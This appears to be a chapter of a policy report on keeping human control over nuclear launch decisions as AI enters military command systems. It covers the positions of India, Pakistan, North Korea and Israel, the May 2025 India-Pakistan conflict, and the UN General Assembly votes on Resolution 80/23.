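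Automation had no significant effect on how likely the MPs thought nuclear use was, or on how much they feared an accident. It made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, a difference of about ten of the 117 MPs. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if automation had no effect, was about 0.01, and on the full seven-point scale it was 0.04. Schwartz and Horowitz seem to have tested only for an increase in the threat's effect, so a stricter test in both directions would roughly double these values. The first p-value implies a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the true effect could be small or quite large.

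Strangely, the MPs became more willing to back down but did not think nuclear use any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. According to the steering-wheel argument, automation works by making the threat more believable, but the MPs, the people closest to real decisions, showed no sign of believing it more.

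Making the vague threat explicit raised the MPs' opposition by 0.39 points on the scale, more than the further 0.18 points added by automation. Explicit threats also worked against Russia by making the public see it as more dangerous and increasing support for defence spending. Automation did not significantly add to these effects, which gives less reason to expect public outrage to deter a government from automating its threats.

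In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real crisis would probably lack that confirmation. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a system that everyone believes is on, and a bluff would presumably do less.

### What a government would give up

Most governments should find it easy to promise that humans will decide on nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that many leaders would take the final step of automating a launch, since computers fail and an enemy might hack them. In their essay on the experiment, they write that a leader might be tempted to do so if they feared that a first strike would kill the leadership, if they feared a very rapid conventional defeat, or if a war was already going badly. These circumstances apply more to a state with a small arsenal or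 a stronger neighbour than to the United States. Such a state could reasonably ask for something in return for giving up the option, and better protection for its forces would be more useful to it than advice on responsible AI.

A state that joined a shared promise not to use automatic systems would benefit because its rivals would give them up too. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel wins only if the other driver keeps theirs, and if both throw them away, they crash. India and Pakistan, for example, would each be in far more danger if both had automatic systems than if neither did. The measured advantage of such systems is also modest, at least among British politicians facing a Russian threat. Leaders in Delhi, Pyongyang or Beijing might react differently.

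Outsiders usually cannot check whether a state is keeping a promise of human control over nuclear launches, but they partly can if the state uses an automatic launch system for blackmail. The threat works only if other states know or suspect that the system exists, so the state has to announce it or at least hint at it. An announcement would publicly break the promise. Hints are harder to deal with, and a state that values them has a reason to prefer silence or vague wording to a clear promise. A refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence that a government has such a system, because a government without one might still want its enemies to wonder.

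The chatbot experiments give governments a different reason to reach an agreement. No state gains leverage from an AI adviser that gives inconsistent answers to identical questions or never suggests a concession, and each would be safer if its rivals tested their decision-support software carefully. But a promise that covers only the launch decision would not require such tests.

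## India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea since 2025

India and Pakistan, two of the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, publicly accept the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Five weeks later the Pakistani ambassador Syed Haider Shah told the Security Council that such decisions "must remain under human control", as Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reported. North Korea, by contrast, has a law that provides for an automatic nuclear strike, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

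### Signing without a title

India, Pakistan and Israel could join the NPT only by giving up their weapons, so they take no part in the P5 process or in decisions at the treaty's conferences. A new meeting of all nine nuclear-armed states would include them, but if the nine governments signed a text as "nuclear states", India and Pakistan would gain a standing that the Security Council denied them in Resolution 1172 after their 1998 tests. Many NPT members would see this as a reward for staying out of the treaty.

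North Korea is a harder case because the UN Security Council has demanded since 2006 that it give up its nuclear weapons. When Donald Trump called it a nuclear power in January 2025, South Korea replied that nobody could recognise it as one. Israel would find it difficult to sign because doing so would confirm that it has nuclear weapons, which it has declined to confirm for about sixty years.

Much depends on the grammatical subject of the sentence.

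| Who makes or receives the promise | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Nuclear-weapon States" | Title of the joint paper of July 2022 | Leaves out all four |
| "States that possess nuclear weapons" | Hypothetical | Israel would have to confirm its arsenal, and others would seem to accept North Korea's |
| "States" | First American declaration, February 2023 | Most signatories would have nothing to control |
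| Nobody in particular | Tewari's sentence, October 2026 | No government has promised anything about its own forces |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows that even a legally binding text can cover nuclear-armed states without identifying them as such. It bans nuclear test explosions by any party and can enter into force only after 44 listed states ratify it. The negotiators chose those 44 partly because they had nuclear reactors, so the list includes all nine nuclear-armed states. Israel signed in 1996 without having to say anything about its arsenal. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, however, so neutral wording helps only when a government can accept the substance of the agreement.

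A text on human control could pair a general sentence like Tewari's, which any government could endorse, with an optional national statement that the sentence describes the country's own forces. India and Pakistan could do both, while Israel could endorse the general sentence alone. All nine nuclear states already sit as equals in the 65-member Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference works by consensus and has negotiated almost nothing since the test ban, but a government can read a national statement into the record without anyone's consent.

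### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites it described as militant camps. The two air forces fought that night. Over the next few days both sides launched many drones, and on 10 May they fired missiles at each other's air bases. The fighting stopped that afternoon after senior officers spoke by hotline. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the fighting as a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers and notes that Indian strikes reached deep into Pakistan.

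Software helped find targets and defend against attack. India used loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target such as a radar and then dive into it. Its army credited Akashteer, an automated network that merges radar data and assigns guns and missiles to incoming aircraft and drones. According to *Rủi ro chiến tranh hạt nhân tăng cao ở Nam Á*, from Vietnam's state broadcaster VOV, Indian officials later described a targeting system that combined live drone, radar and satellite data with twenty years of intelligence, and put its accuracy at about 94 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a hit.

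Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have used AI in its nuclear command during the fighting. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, from a network of security specialists in the Asia-Pacific, argues that AI can matter even outside nuclear command, because leaders who believe that an enemy is tracking their command posts may escalate early. Drone strikes can also be hard to attribute, because both countries fly imported models, launch sites may be hidden, and armed groups may have drones too. APLN (2026) warns that a misattributed drone strike, together with automated air defences, could escalate a conflict further than anyone intended.

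False information also spread during the fighting. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* treats disinformation as one of three ways AI could start an unintended war, and uses the May conflict as its example. In one fake video, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft, and several Indian outlets reported it as real. A nuclear command has better sources than television, but the public and the politicians who pressure a leader may not.

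Warning times were very short. A cruise missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers 300 kilometres in about five minutes, and radar may detect it late because it flies low. India targeted Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later claimed the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. He was praising Trump for stopping the war, so he had some reason to exaggerate the danger.

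His number is believable as a detection time, but Pakistan's leaders had longer than that to decide how to respond. A single missile could not have destroyed Pakistan's arsenal, so they could wait for the impact, and they evidently did. Software that identified the missile faster would mainly have helped get people into shelters. The danger would be greater in a future conflict with more missiles. Pakistan is preparing for such a conflict, and in August 2025 it announced a new army rocket force for conventional strikes.

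On 10 May Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that it had met. Many observers took the announcement as a warning to the United States as well as India. To India this looked like an old tactic, and two days later Narendra Modi said the country would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". Indian officials who think Pakistan talks up nuclear danger to protect itself from conventional retaliation will be wary of any agreement based on that danger.

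### India's terms

Since 2003, only the Political Council of India's Nuclear Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, has had the power to authorise a nuclear strike. A second council, under the national security adviser, advises it and carries out its orders through a military command. The government has also approved secret alternate chains of command for retaliation. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first but reserves the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with them.

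Tewari's statement in October 2026 repeated, almost word for word, one that the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, had made at the Conference on Disarmament on 24 February. News On Air (2026), the news service of India's state broadcaster, also reported Misri's view that human judgement and oversight are essential when armed forces use AI. India has a domestic framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists the framework's five pillars as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. These are sensible tests for any military software but do not set rules for a nuclear crisis.

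India nevertheless declined to endorse the REAIM texts in Seoul and A Coruña and abstained on Resolution 80/23. In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026), a former consultant to India's foreign ministry writing in a personal capacity, reads the abstention as a complaint about process. On this view, a norm lasts only if every state helps to write it and none has lighter duties than the others. India also worries that too much talk of risk could stigmatise technology that poorer countries need. India could be accused of wanting credit for the principle without endorsing the texts, but its suspicion of rules written by the five is at least consistent with its half-century outside a treaty that divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not.

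The promise would constrain India very little at present. The Observer Research Foundation sees little indication that Delhi will automate its nuclear command in the short or medium term, because politicians guard their control and India's military AI is at an early stage. It still urges India to upgrade its command network so that the country can survive an attack and retaliate. A pledge limited to the launch decision would allow that upgrade, but Delhi would need to look more carefully at a pledge covering everything that informs the decision. Perry World House adds a reason not to rush the technical details, since armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement made now to remain relevant for years.

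India would gain most from the same promise by China. The Observer Research Foundation stresses that India faces two nuclear-armed neighbours, and Delhi has long resisted arrangements that treat its arsenal as an issue only between India and Pakistan. China has cited Resolution 1172 when declining to discuss nuclear weapons with India as an equal.

If China is keeping the promise it made in Lima to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, India already benefits. A state can aim fewer missiles at one rival than at another, but it could hardly keep people in charge of a launch against America while letting a machine decide on one against India. India still lacks a Chinese statement addressed to it, which would give it standing and something to cite in a dispute.

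An understanding on AI and nuclear weapons would suit India and China better than most nuclear states, because both also promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In October India said again that it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into multilateral legal arrangements. A joint text could include commitments on both AI and no first use. But if India made no first use a condition for a wider agreement, Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France would almost certainly refuse.

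France is probably the best placed of the three Western nuclear powers to approach India. It has sold India fighter aircraft, reacted mildly to India's 1998 nuclear tests and co-chaired the 2025 AI summit in Paris with Modi. It would do best to ask for a national statement that repeats what Misri and Tewari have said and does not mention the NPT.

### Pakistan's offer

Pakistan endorsed the texts from both Seoul and A Coruña, so supporting the narrower Lima sentence would mean agreeing to less than it already has.

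The prime minister chairs Pakistan's National Command Authority, created in 2000, and a military secretariat called the Strategic Plans Division runs the arsenal from day to day. A constitutional amendment of November 2025 strengthened the army's hold by creating a commander for the strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the recommendation of its chief. These arrangements are compatible with human control, but given the army's role, Pakistan would find it harder to repeat Britain's phrase, "human political control", convincingly. A drafter who wants Pakistan's signature should leave out "political".

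Pakistan has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first, because it wants to deter India's larger conventional forces. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence analyst, mentions in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that Pakistan's early-warning system is weak. A state that cannot see an attack coming has little use for a system that launches automatically on warning. Pakistan might be more tempted to let officers in the field fire short-range nuclear weapons before Indian troops overrun them. It insists that its control is centralised, but a promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons would not forbid such delegation.

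In November 2026, Shah also said that AI must never be used to target nuclear command, control and communications systems. A ban would address Pakistan's fear of an attack on its network, which the May 2025 conflict made concrete, and would protect India's network too. India might object that the same headquarters and cables often serve conventional forces, so a ban could shelter much of Pakistan's army. It might also ask why an attack planned by AI should be worse than one planned by officers. A ban that covered only the links carrying nuclear orders and warnings, but prohibited disrupting them by any means, would be easier to defend on both points.

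An understanding would appeal to Pakistan as a restraint on India, and the basic promise would require it to give up almost nothing. China, Pakistan's main arms supplier, could encourage it to repeat the Lima sentence. However, Pakistan would be a poor public sponsor of the idea because India would suspect a trap.

### A base in three existing agreements

India and Pakistan already have three nuclear agreements that require only modest commitments and do not mention either country's nuclear status. Under the oldest, signed in December 1988, each side promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations. The two countries have exchanged lists of these sites every 1 January since 1992. They did so again in 2026, less than eight months after bombing each other's air bases and after India had suspended its participation in their treaty on sharing river water.

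The 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to notify each other at least three days before the start of a five-day window in which they plan to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. Each country must also keep test launch sites at least 40 kilometres from the border and impact areas at least 75 kilometres from it. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles.

In February 2007 India and Pakistan signed an agreement on accidents involving nuclear weapons. It follows the American–Soviet agreement of 1971, covering each side's own safeguards and requiring each to notify the other immediately of a dangerous accident. They extended it for five years in 2012 and again in 2017, but its status since 2022 is less clear.

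In March 2022, India mistakenly fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, where it landed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. None of the three agreements clearly required a warning, since the one on tests did not cover an accidental launch and the one on nuclear accidents did not clearly cover an unarmed missile. India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly. People had been in control of the missile throughout, but this did not prevent the accident. India blamed a technical malfunction at first, and later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure.

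A regional pledge would fit best in the 2007 agreement. When renewing or confirming it, each government could add a paragraph stating that its safeguards include a human decision before any nuclear use. The governments could expand the notification rules separately. The European Leadership Network suggests regular tests of hotlines, procedures for AI incidents, and notice of exercises involving autonomous systems or systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. For South Asia, adding cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement would probably do more good than any agreement specifically about AI.

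India would still want China involved. One possible setting is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group whose full members include China, Russia, India and Pakistan. A sentence in one of its declarations could cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states without raising the question of their status under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the organisation works by consensus, and in June 2025 India refused to sign a joint statement by its defence ministers because it did not mention the Pahalgam attack. Separate national statements issued in the same week would carry less weight but would be harder for one state to block.

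### North Korea's automatic strike

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) quotes the central clause, under which "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system. The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance". The law also gives Kim Jong Un sole authority to use nuclear weapons and allows him to use them first in several loosely worded circumstances.

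Later changes to the constitution have muddied the picture.

| Text | Who may order nuclear use | If an attack threatens the command |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 law | Kim, as supreme commander | No provision |
| 2022 law | Kim, as head of the State Affairs Commission | An automatic and immediate strike under a prior plan |
| 2023 constitution, Article 103 | Kim commands all armed forces, with no separate mention of nuclear ones | No provision |
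| 2026 constitution, Article 89 | Kim, who may delegate the authority | No automatic strike, though delegation is possible |

South Korea released North Korea's newest constitution in May 2026. Fox News then reported that an update required an automatic strike if an enemy killed Kim, but the sentence it quoted is almost identical to a clause in a 2022 law. Article 89 of the constitution contains no such order in the translation printed in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). It says that Kim "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation. The institute's commentary says "should delegate", which would be a much stronger rule, but 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), like the translation, treats delegation as optional. Fox News therefore appears to have reported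 an old law as new, although that law is not known to have lapsed.

"Automatically" could mean that a machine fires the missiles. Lee thinks the clause probably describes something like the Soviet Perimeter system, which North Korea would try to build in the long term, and he doubts that it refers to delegation. According to 38 North, Kim had most likely arranged for others to launch if he could not, and the 2022 law already reflected this. On that reading, "automatically" means that officers would carry out standing orders without waiting for new ones. The 2026 constitution favors this reading, since a leader with a reliable machine would have less need to write delegation into his basic law, though he could still want both. North Korea boasted in 2014 of having automated its missile launch systems, according to the Nautilus Institute, but that may refer to preparing and firing a missile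 faster after a human order.

If officers launch the weapons, North Korea could endorse the Lima sentence without changing anything, but its law would still be dangerous. A British submarine commander opens the prime minister's letter after the government has been destroyed, whereas the North Korean clause applies when the command system is only "in danger", which someone has to judge. A ballistic missile can fly the roughly 200 kilometres between Seoul and Pyongyang in a little over three minutes, and Lee thinks North Korea has weak early warning. An officer who lost contact with the capital during a crisis might not be able to tell an attack meant to kill the leadership from a cyber attack or a power cut. Ellen Kim raised a similar worry in 2022, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, about how automation at lower levels of command would affect stability in a crisis.

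South Korea openly plans to strike North Korea's leadership if nuclear war threatens, and it has rehearsed this with the United States. The North's clause threatening retaliation after Kim's death is meant to make such a strike pointless. South Korea adopted its plans in response to the North's nuclear weapons and is unlikely to drop them in return for a statement on AI.

Kim Jong Un toured munitions factories in September 2026 and called for modernisation through AI and automation, according to *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades* (Reddy, 2026). In *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, Kim Sang-bae describes small models that run on older or consumer chips and help with reconnaissance images, target tracking and drones. In October North Korea also demonstrated such software in rocket launchers and cruise missiles. These uses involve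 finding and hitting targets and are not evidence of an automatic launch system.

Kim most wants an agreement to recognise North Korea as a nuclear weapons state, which is what other governments least want to grant. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* (2022), from IFANS, part of South Korea's diplomatic academy, describes the law as part of an effort to appear as a "responsible nuclear weapons state", and perhaps to reassure China and Russia. A text signed by nine nuclear powers would therefore be valuable to him, but the neutral wording that makes a text tolerable to Seoul and Tokyo removes most of that value.

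The wish to reassure Beijing may be more useful. China shares a border with North Korea and would suffer from a mistaken launch, so it could ask privately for an assurance that "automatically" refers to people acting on standing orders. Russia, now North Korea's treaty ally, could also ask. Kim would lose some useful uncertainty but keep the threat of retaliation, because standing orders also deter a decapitation strike. A private answer would be hard to verify but better than guessing.

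### Israel's silence

Israel says only that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and it publishes nothing about who could order their use. The historian Avner Cohen has reported that in October 1973, as Egyptian and Syrian forces advanced, defence minister Moshe Dayan suggested preparing for a nuclear demonstration and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. If his account is right, human control worked on that occasion because Meir overruled Dayan.

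Israel has far more experience with decision support in conventional war. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, its forces in Gaza reportedly used systems called Habsora, Lavender, Fire Factory and Where's Daddy to propose targets and plan strikes. The systems reportedly let analysts find up to 100 targets in a day, where they had once found roughly 50 in a year. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted officers who said they had spent around 20 seconds approving some targets. The military rejected this account and said that analysts examine each target independently. The dispute is about how much checking a person must do before their approval counts as control, which the Lima sentence does not specify.

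Israel attended the first REAIM summit but did not endorse its call to action or the later Seoul and A Coruña texts. It appears to have endorsed the American declaration of November 2023, after the nuclear clause had been removed. That would fit a government that will discuss responsible military AI in general but avoids statements about nuclear forces. Israel and North Korea both voted against Resolution 80/23.

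A shared promise would bring Israel few direct benefits, since none of its enemies in the region has nuclear weapons and a promise by India or China would not make it noticeably safer. The drawbacks depend almost entirely on the wording. Saying "We will maintain human control over our nuclear weapons" would end decades of ambiguity about whether Israel has them, while "decisions to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" would reveal nothing. Arab governments that have pressed Israel for years to join the NPT may object even to the second wording, because it would let Israel stay silent about whether it has nuclear weapons.

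Only the United States has much chance of persuading Israel, and it would do better to ask quietly. Israel could join a general sentence that every state can endorse, or not oppose it. If it does neither, the other eight nuclear states would lose little by going ahead, since there is no public evidence that Israel wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

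## United Nations votes and treaty conferences, 2025–2026

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which calls for humans to keep control of nuclear command systems. Mexico led the drafting. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 states abstaining and 22 not voting. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Six voted against, including the three that had promised human control in 2022, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

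Four of the nine nuclear-armed states repeated the promise of human control while explaining why they had not supported the text, so the vote does not show that all nine reject human control.

### What the Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs, the numbered ones that set out what the Assembly wants done. In the first, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI, until the weapons are eliminated.

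No nuclear-armed state had promised quite what the Assembly demanded. In Lima, Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wider 2022 pledge covers actions "critical" to informing and executing that decision. The Assembly's demand covers whole systems and has no such qualifier. Read literally, it would require a person to oversee a relay that automatically passes a message from one radio station to the next. Read more loosely, it would require someone to be in charge of the system as a whole, and every nuclear-armed state would probably say it already meets that requirement. A government deciding how to vote could not be sure which reading others would later hold it to.

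In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges "nuclear-weapon States" that have not yet done so to publish policies on AI in these systems. The policies should affirm human control and promise that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly also urges these states to put the policies into practice and, as far as national security allows, voluntarily tell other states how they are doing so. If the term has its NPT meaning, the request does not apply to Pakistan or Israel. India and North Korea call themselves nuclear-weapon states, but other governments mostly do not. The demand in the first paragraph avoids this problem because it names no group of states.

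The third paragraph calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. The fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. The resolution creates no new committee, sets no deadline and imposes no duty to report.

The preamble quoted the Lima sentence and urged "other similar explicit declarations". It also quoted the 2022 pledge but credited it only to France and Britain, although the United States had signed the same paper.

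### How the nine and their allies voted

The main debate took place in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member state has a seat. The committee approved the text on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* names the United States, Britain, France and Russia as the governments that asked for votes. Delegations also voted separately on a paragraph in the preamble about AI's technical failings, such as hallucinations, and on the paragraph about the next year's agenda. The table follows that day's official roll call, published in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

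| State | AI's technical failings | Agenda for 2026 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
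| Pakistan | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| Australia | For | For | For |
| Japan | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| Canada | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| Belgium | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| South Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Turkey | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

The nine nuclear-armed states voted the same way on the whole text in December. The other opponents in that vote were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

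All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons abstained in the committee, making up two thirds of the abstentions. They usually vote against nuclear resolutions they dislike. On the same day in December, a resolution supporting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) passed by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. The AI resolution had almost the same support but only a fifth as many opponents. Japan, for example, voted against the TPNW resolution in committee but abstained on the AI resolution.

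In the votes on individual paragraphs, Pakistan supported the passage on AI's technical failings, so it evidently shares at least that concern. South Korea voted against the passage, although it had hosted the summit that produced the Seoul clause, and even North Korea only abstained. Japan, Canada and Belgium could not support the text but wanted the Assembly to keep discussing the subject.

There was no separate vote on the first operative paragraph, which concerns human control. Such a vote would have shown which states disagreed with the principle and which objected to something else in the resolution. The four governments that called for votes may have wanted to avoid one on this paragraph, because opposing it would have looked alarming and supporting it would have meant accepting the Assembly's demand.

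### Objections to the principle and the wording

No nuclear-armed state is known to have argued that a machine should be allowed to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered for Britain and the United States, devotes three sentences to the resolution. The three governments say they could not support it and complain that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then reiterate their commitment to human control, using the broader wording of 2022.

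With the last sentence, the Trump administration renewed a Biden-era pledge in front of the whole membership. Three days later, the American delegate referred other delegations to the joint statement, so the United States did not leave the matter to France alone.

India also affirmed the principle but declined to support the text. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made transcript, the Indian delegate said on 3 November that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans", more than three months before the foreign secretary said much the same in Geneva. India used "should" in its later statements. "Would" sounds more like a description of India's own practice, but one word in an automatic transcript is weak evidence.

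Most of the stated objections concerned wording. India said that some of the concepts lacked a common understanding, that AI might improve nuclear command systems, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. It did not cite who writes the rules as a reason for abstaining, although Ballawar reads the abstention as a complaint about this and may be right about India's general attitude. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that Pakistan thought the text left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose. They describe China's reasoning only as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states.

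Russia's objection went furthest. Its delegate argued that any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control. This is reasonable, given that American and Chinese specialists do not even mean the same thing by "NC3". But the same argument would rule out the sentence that the United States and China adopted in Lima without defining its terms.

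The demand covers entire command systems, not just the launch decision. This is the biggest difference between the text and what the nuclear-armed states had already accepted, and their lawyers probably noticed it, but nobody seems to have objected publicly. Delegates may not have wanted to explain which parts of a nuclear command system should be free of human oversight.

### Too few benefits

The Western complaint about AI's benefits is hard to assess. Mennesson and Harjani report that it concerned benefits for nuclear command systems, but the three governments referred only to AI applications in general. The drafters had included a paragraph on opportunities, but those they listed all concern disarmament, such as using AI to help verify that a state has dismantled its weapons. They did not mention that better software could end a false alarm sooner, the benefit that a government with an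 early-warning system would care about most.

Other governments made almost the same criticism but voted differently. Australia wanted more balance but voted in favour. Switzerland also voted in favour, though it thought the text could have shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that the passage on technical failings confused AI's particular weaknesses with faults any computer can have. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. The United States, Britain and France voted against.

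A lack of balance may therefore explain an abstention, but it cannot fully explain a vote against the text. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the opponents wanted to stop the Assembly from creating expectations about how they run their nuclear forces. This explanation fits the opponents' behaviour over several years. The same three Western governments endorsed the Seoul clause, which had a similar scope, but they had chosen that wording themselves.

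They had a legitimate reason to be wary, because a government that votes for a demand can expect other states to ask each year how it is complying. It could not answer convincingly about nuclear command systems without disclosing information it has good reason to keep secret.

### Disarmament language and the choice of forum

The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears four times in the resolution. No nuclear-armed state is reported to have cited it as a reason for its vote, though these states might be expected to dislike it. In the same joint statement, France, Britain and the United States objected to references to the TPNW in four other drafts. Resolution 80/23 does not refer to that treaty, which probably helped Mexico get the allies to abstain rather than vote against it.

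Other states raised concerns about disarmament. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original text's ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. It also disliked the title because it considered the risks "real and not possible". Zimbabwe (2025) explained that it supported the text "not as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". Governments that consider these weapons unacceptable are in an uncomfortable position when they ask the owners to manage them more carefully. The word "pending" lets them ask for this while still demanding disarmament.

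Russia was also the clearest about where the subject should be discussed. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that governments should discuss AI in nuclear forces together with other questions of strategic stability, and mainly among nuclear-armed states. The delegate also urged others to vote against the text. Russia has a point on the forum, since only nine governments can carry out the promise. But all the other states would suffer from a nuclear war, and some of the nine have no regular talks with one another where they could raise the subject.

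On 3 November the American delegate told the committee that disarmament was held up by China and Russia's refusal to engage in serious arms control, not by a shortage of conferences, working groups or joint statements. The remark was not aimed at Mexico's text in particular, but it suggests that Washington would have been unenthusiastic about the third paragraph, which calls for that kind of meeting.

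Israel and North Korea do not appear among the governments that explained their votes on the resolution. On 30 October, North Korea had told the committee that none of its resolutions should put North Korea's right to nuclear weapons up for discussion. It was speaking about other drafts, but the same attitude would explain its vote on this one.

### What Mexico said

Under the Assembly's rules, sponsors may not explain their votes on their own proposals, so the record contains no point-by-point reply to the objections. Mexico came closest to giving one in its speech introducing the text on 30 October, before it had heard most of them. Fifteen other states, including Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, had sponsored the resolution by the time of the committee vote.

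Mexico told the committee that consultations had begun in July and that the draft came from proposals by many delegations. It said the resolution would cost nothing and create no mechanism or new process, probably to reassure governments worried about an expanding UN role. This partly answers the Russian objection, because the resolution does not prevent the nuclear-armed states from holding their own talks. Mexico did not address the question of definitions, arguing instead that the Assembly had to begin somewhere and that doing nothing would increase the risk of catastrophe.

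The changes during the consultations were a more practical answer. Switzerland praised Mexico for improving the text's focus and balance to broaden support, and Japan also acknowledged the revisions. The changes may have led some states to abstain rather than vote against the text, but they did not gain the vote of any nuclear-armed state.

### The other AI resolution

On the same day, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58, on AI in the military domain, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan are on neither list, so they presumably voted in favour.

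The second text received 167 votes to the first's 118 partly because it requires so little. In it, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, but demanded nothing of any state's forces. The exchanges were to last three days in 2026 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Delegations voted separately on 14 of the text's paragraphs, and in December none of these drew more than four votes against.

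The comparison shows that the opponents of Resolution 80/23 objected to different things. Britain and France can accept UN discussion of military AI but objected to this nuclear text. The United States objected to both, on broader grounds. It told the committee that the military AI text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. That description is out of proportion to a three-day meeting, but it matches what Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen a year later.

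According to Klare, the United States had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. Its position changed under a new administration, which suggests that a vote against one of these texts may not be permanent.

### A failed review and a boycotted one

General Assembly Resolution 80/23 had asked parties to relevant treaties to take up human control at their meetings. The first major opportunity was the NPT Review Conference in spring 2026, which all five nuclear-weapon states could attend as parties. Any text agreed there would have had their consent, which a majority vote in the General Assembly does not require.

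After four weeks of talks, the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after those of 2015 and 2022. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said he would not put the text forward for adoption. By the last day, negotiators had removed several contested passages, including a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", expressions of concern about North Korea, and a direct call for American and Russian talks on a successor to New START, according to an AFP report carried by Geo News (2026). A paragraph on Iran was still in dispute.

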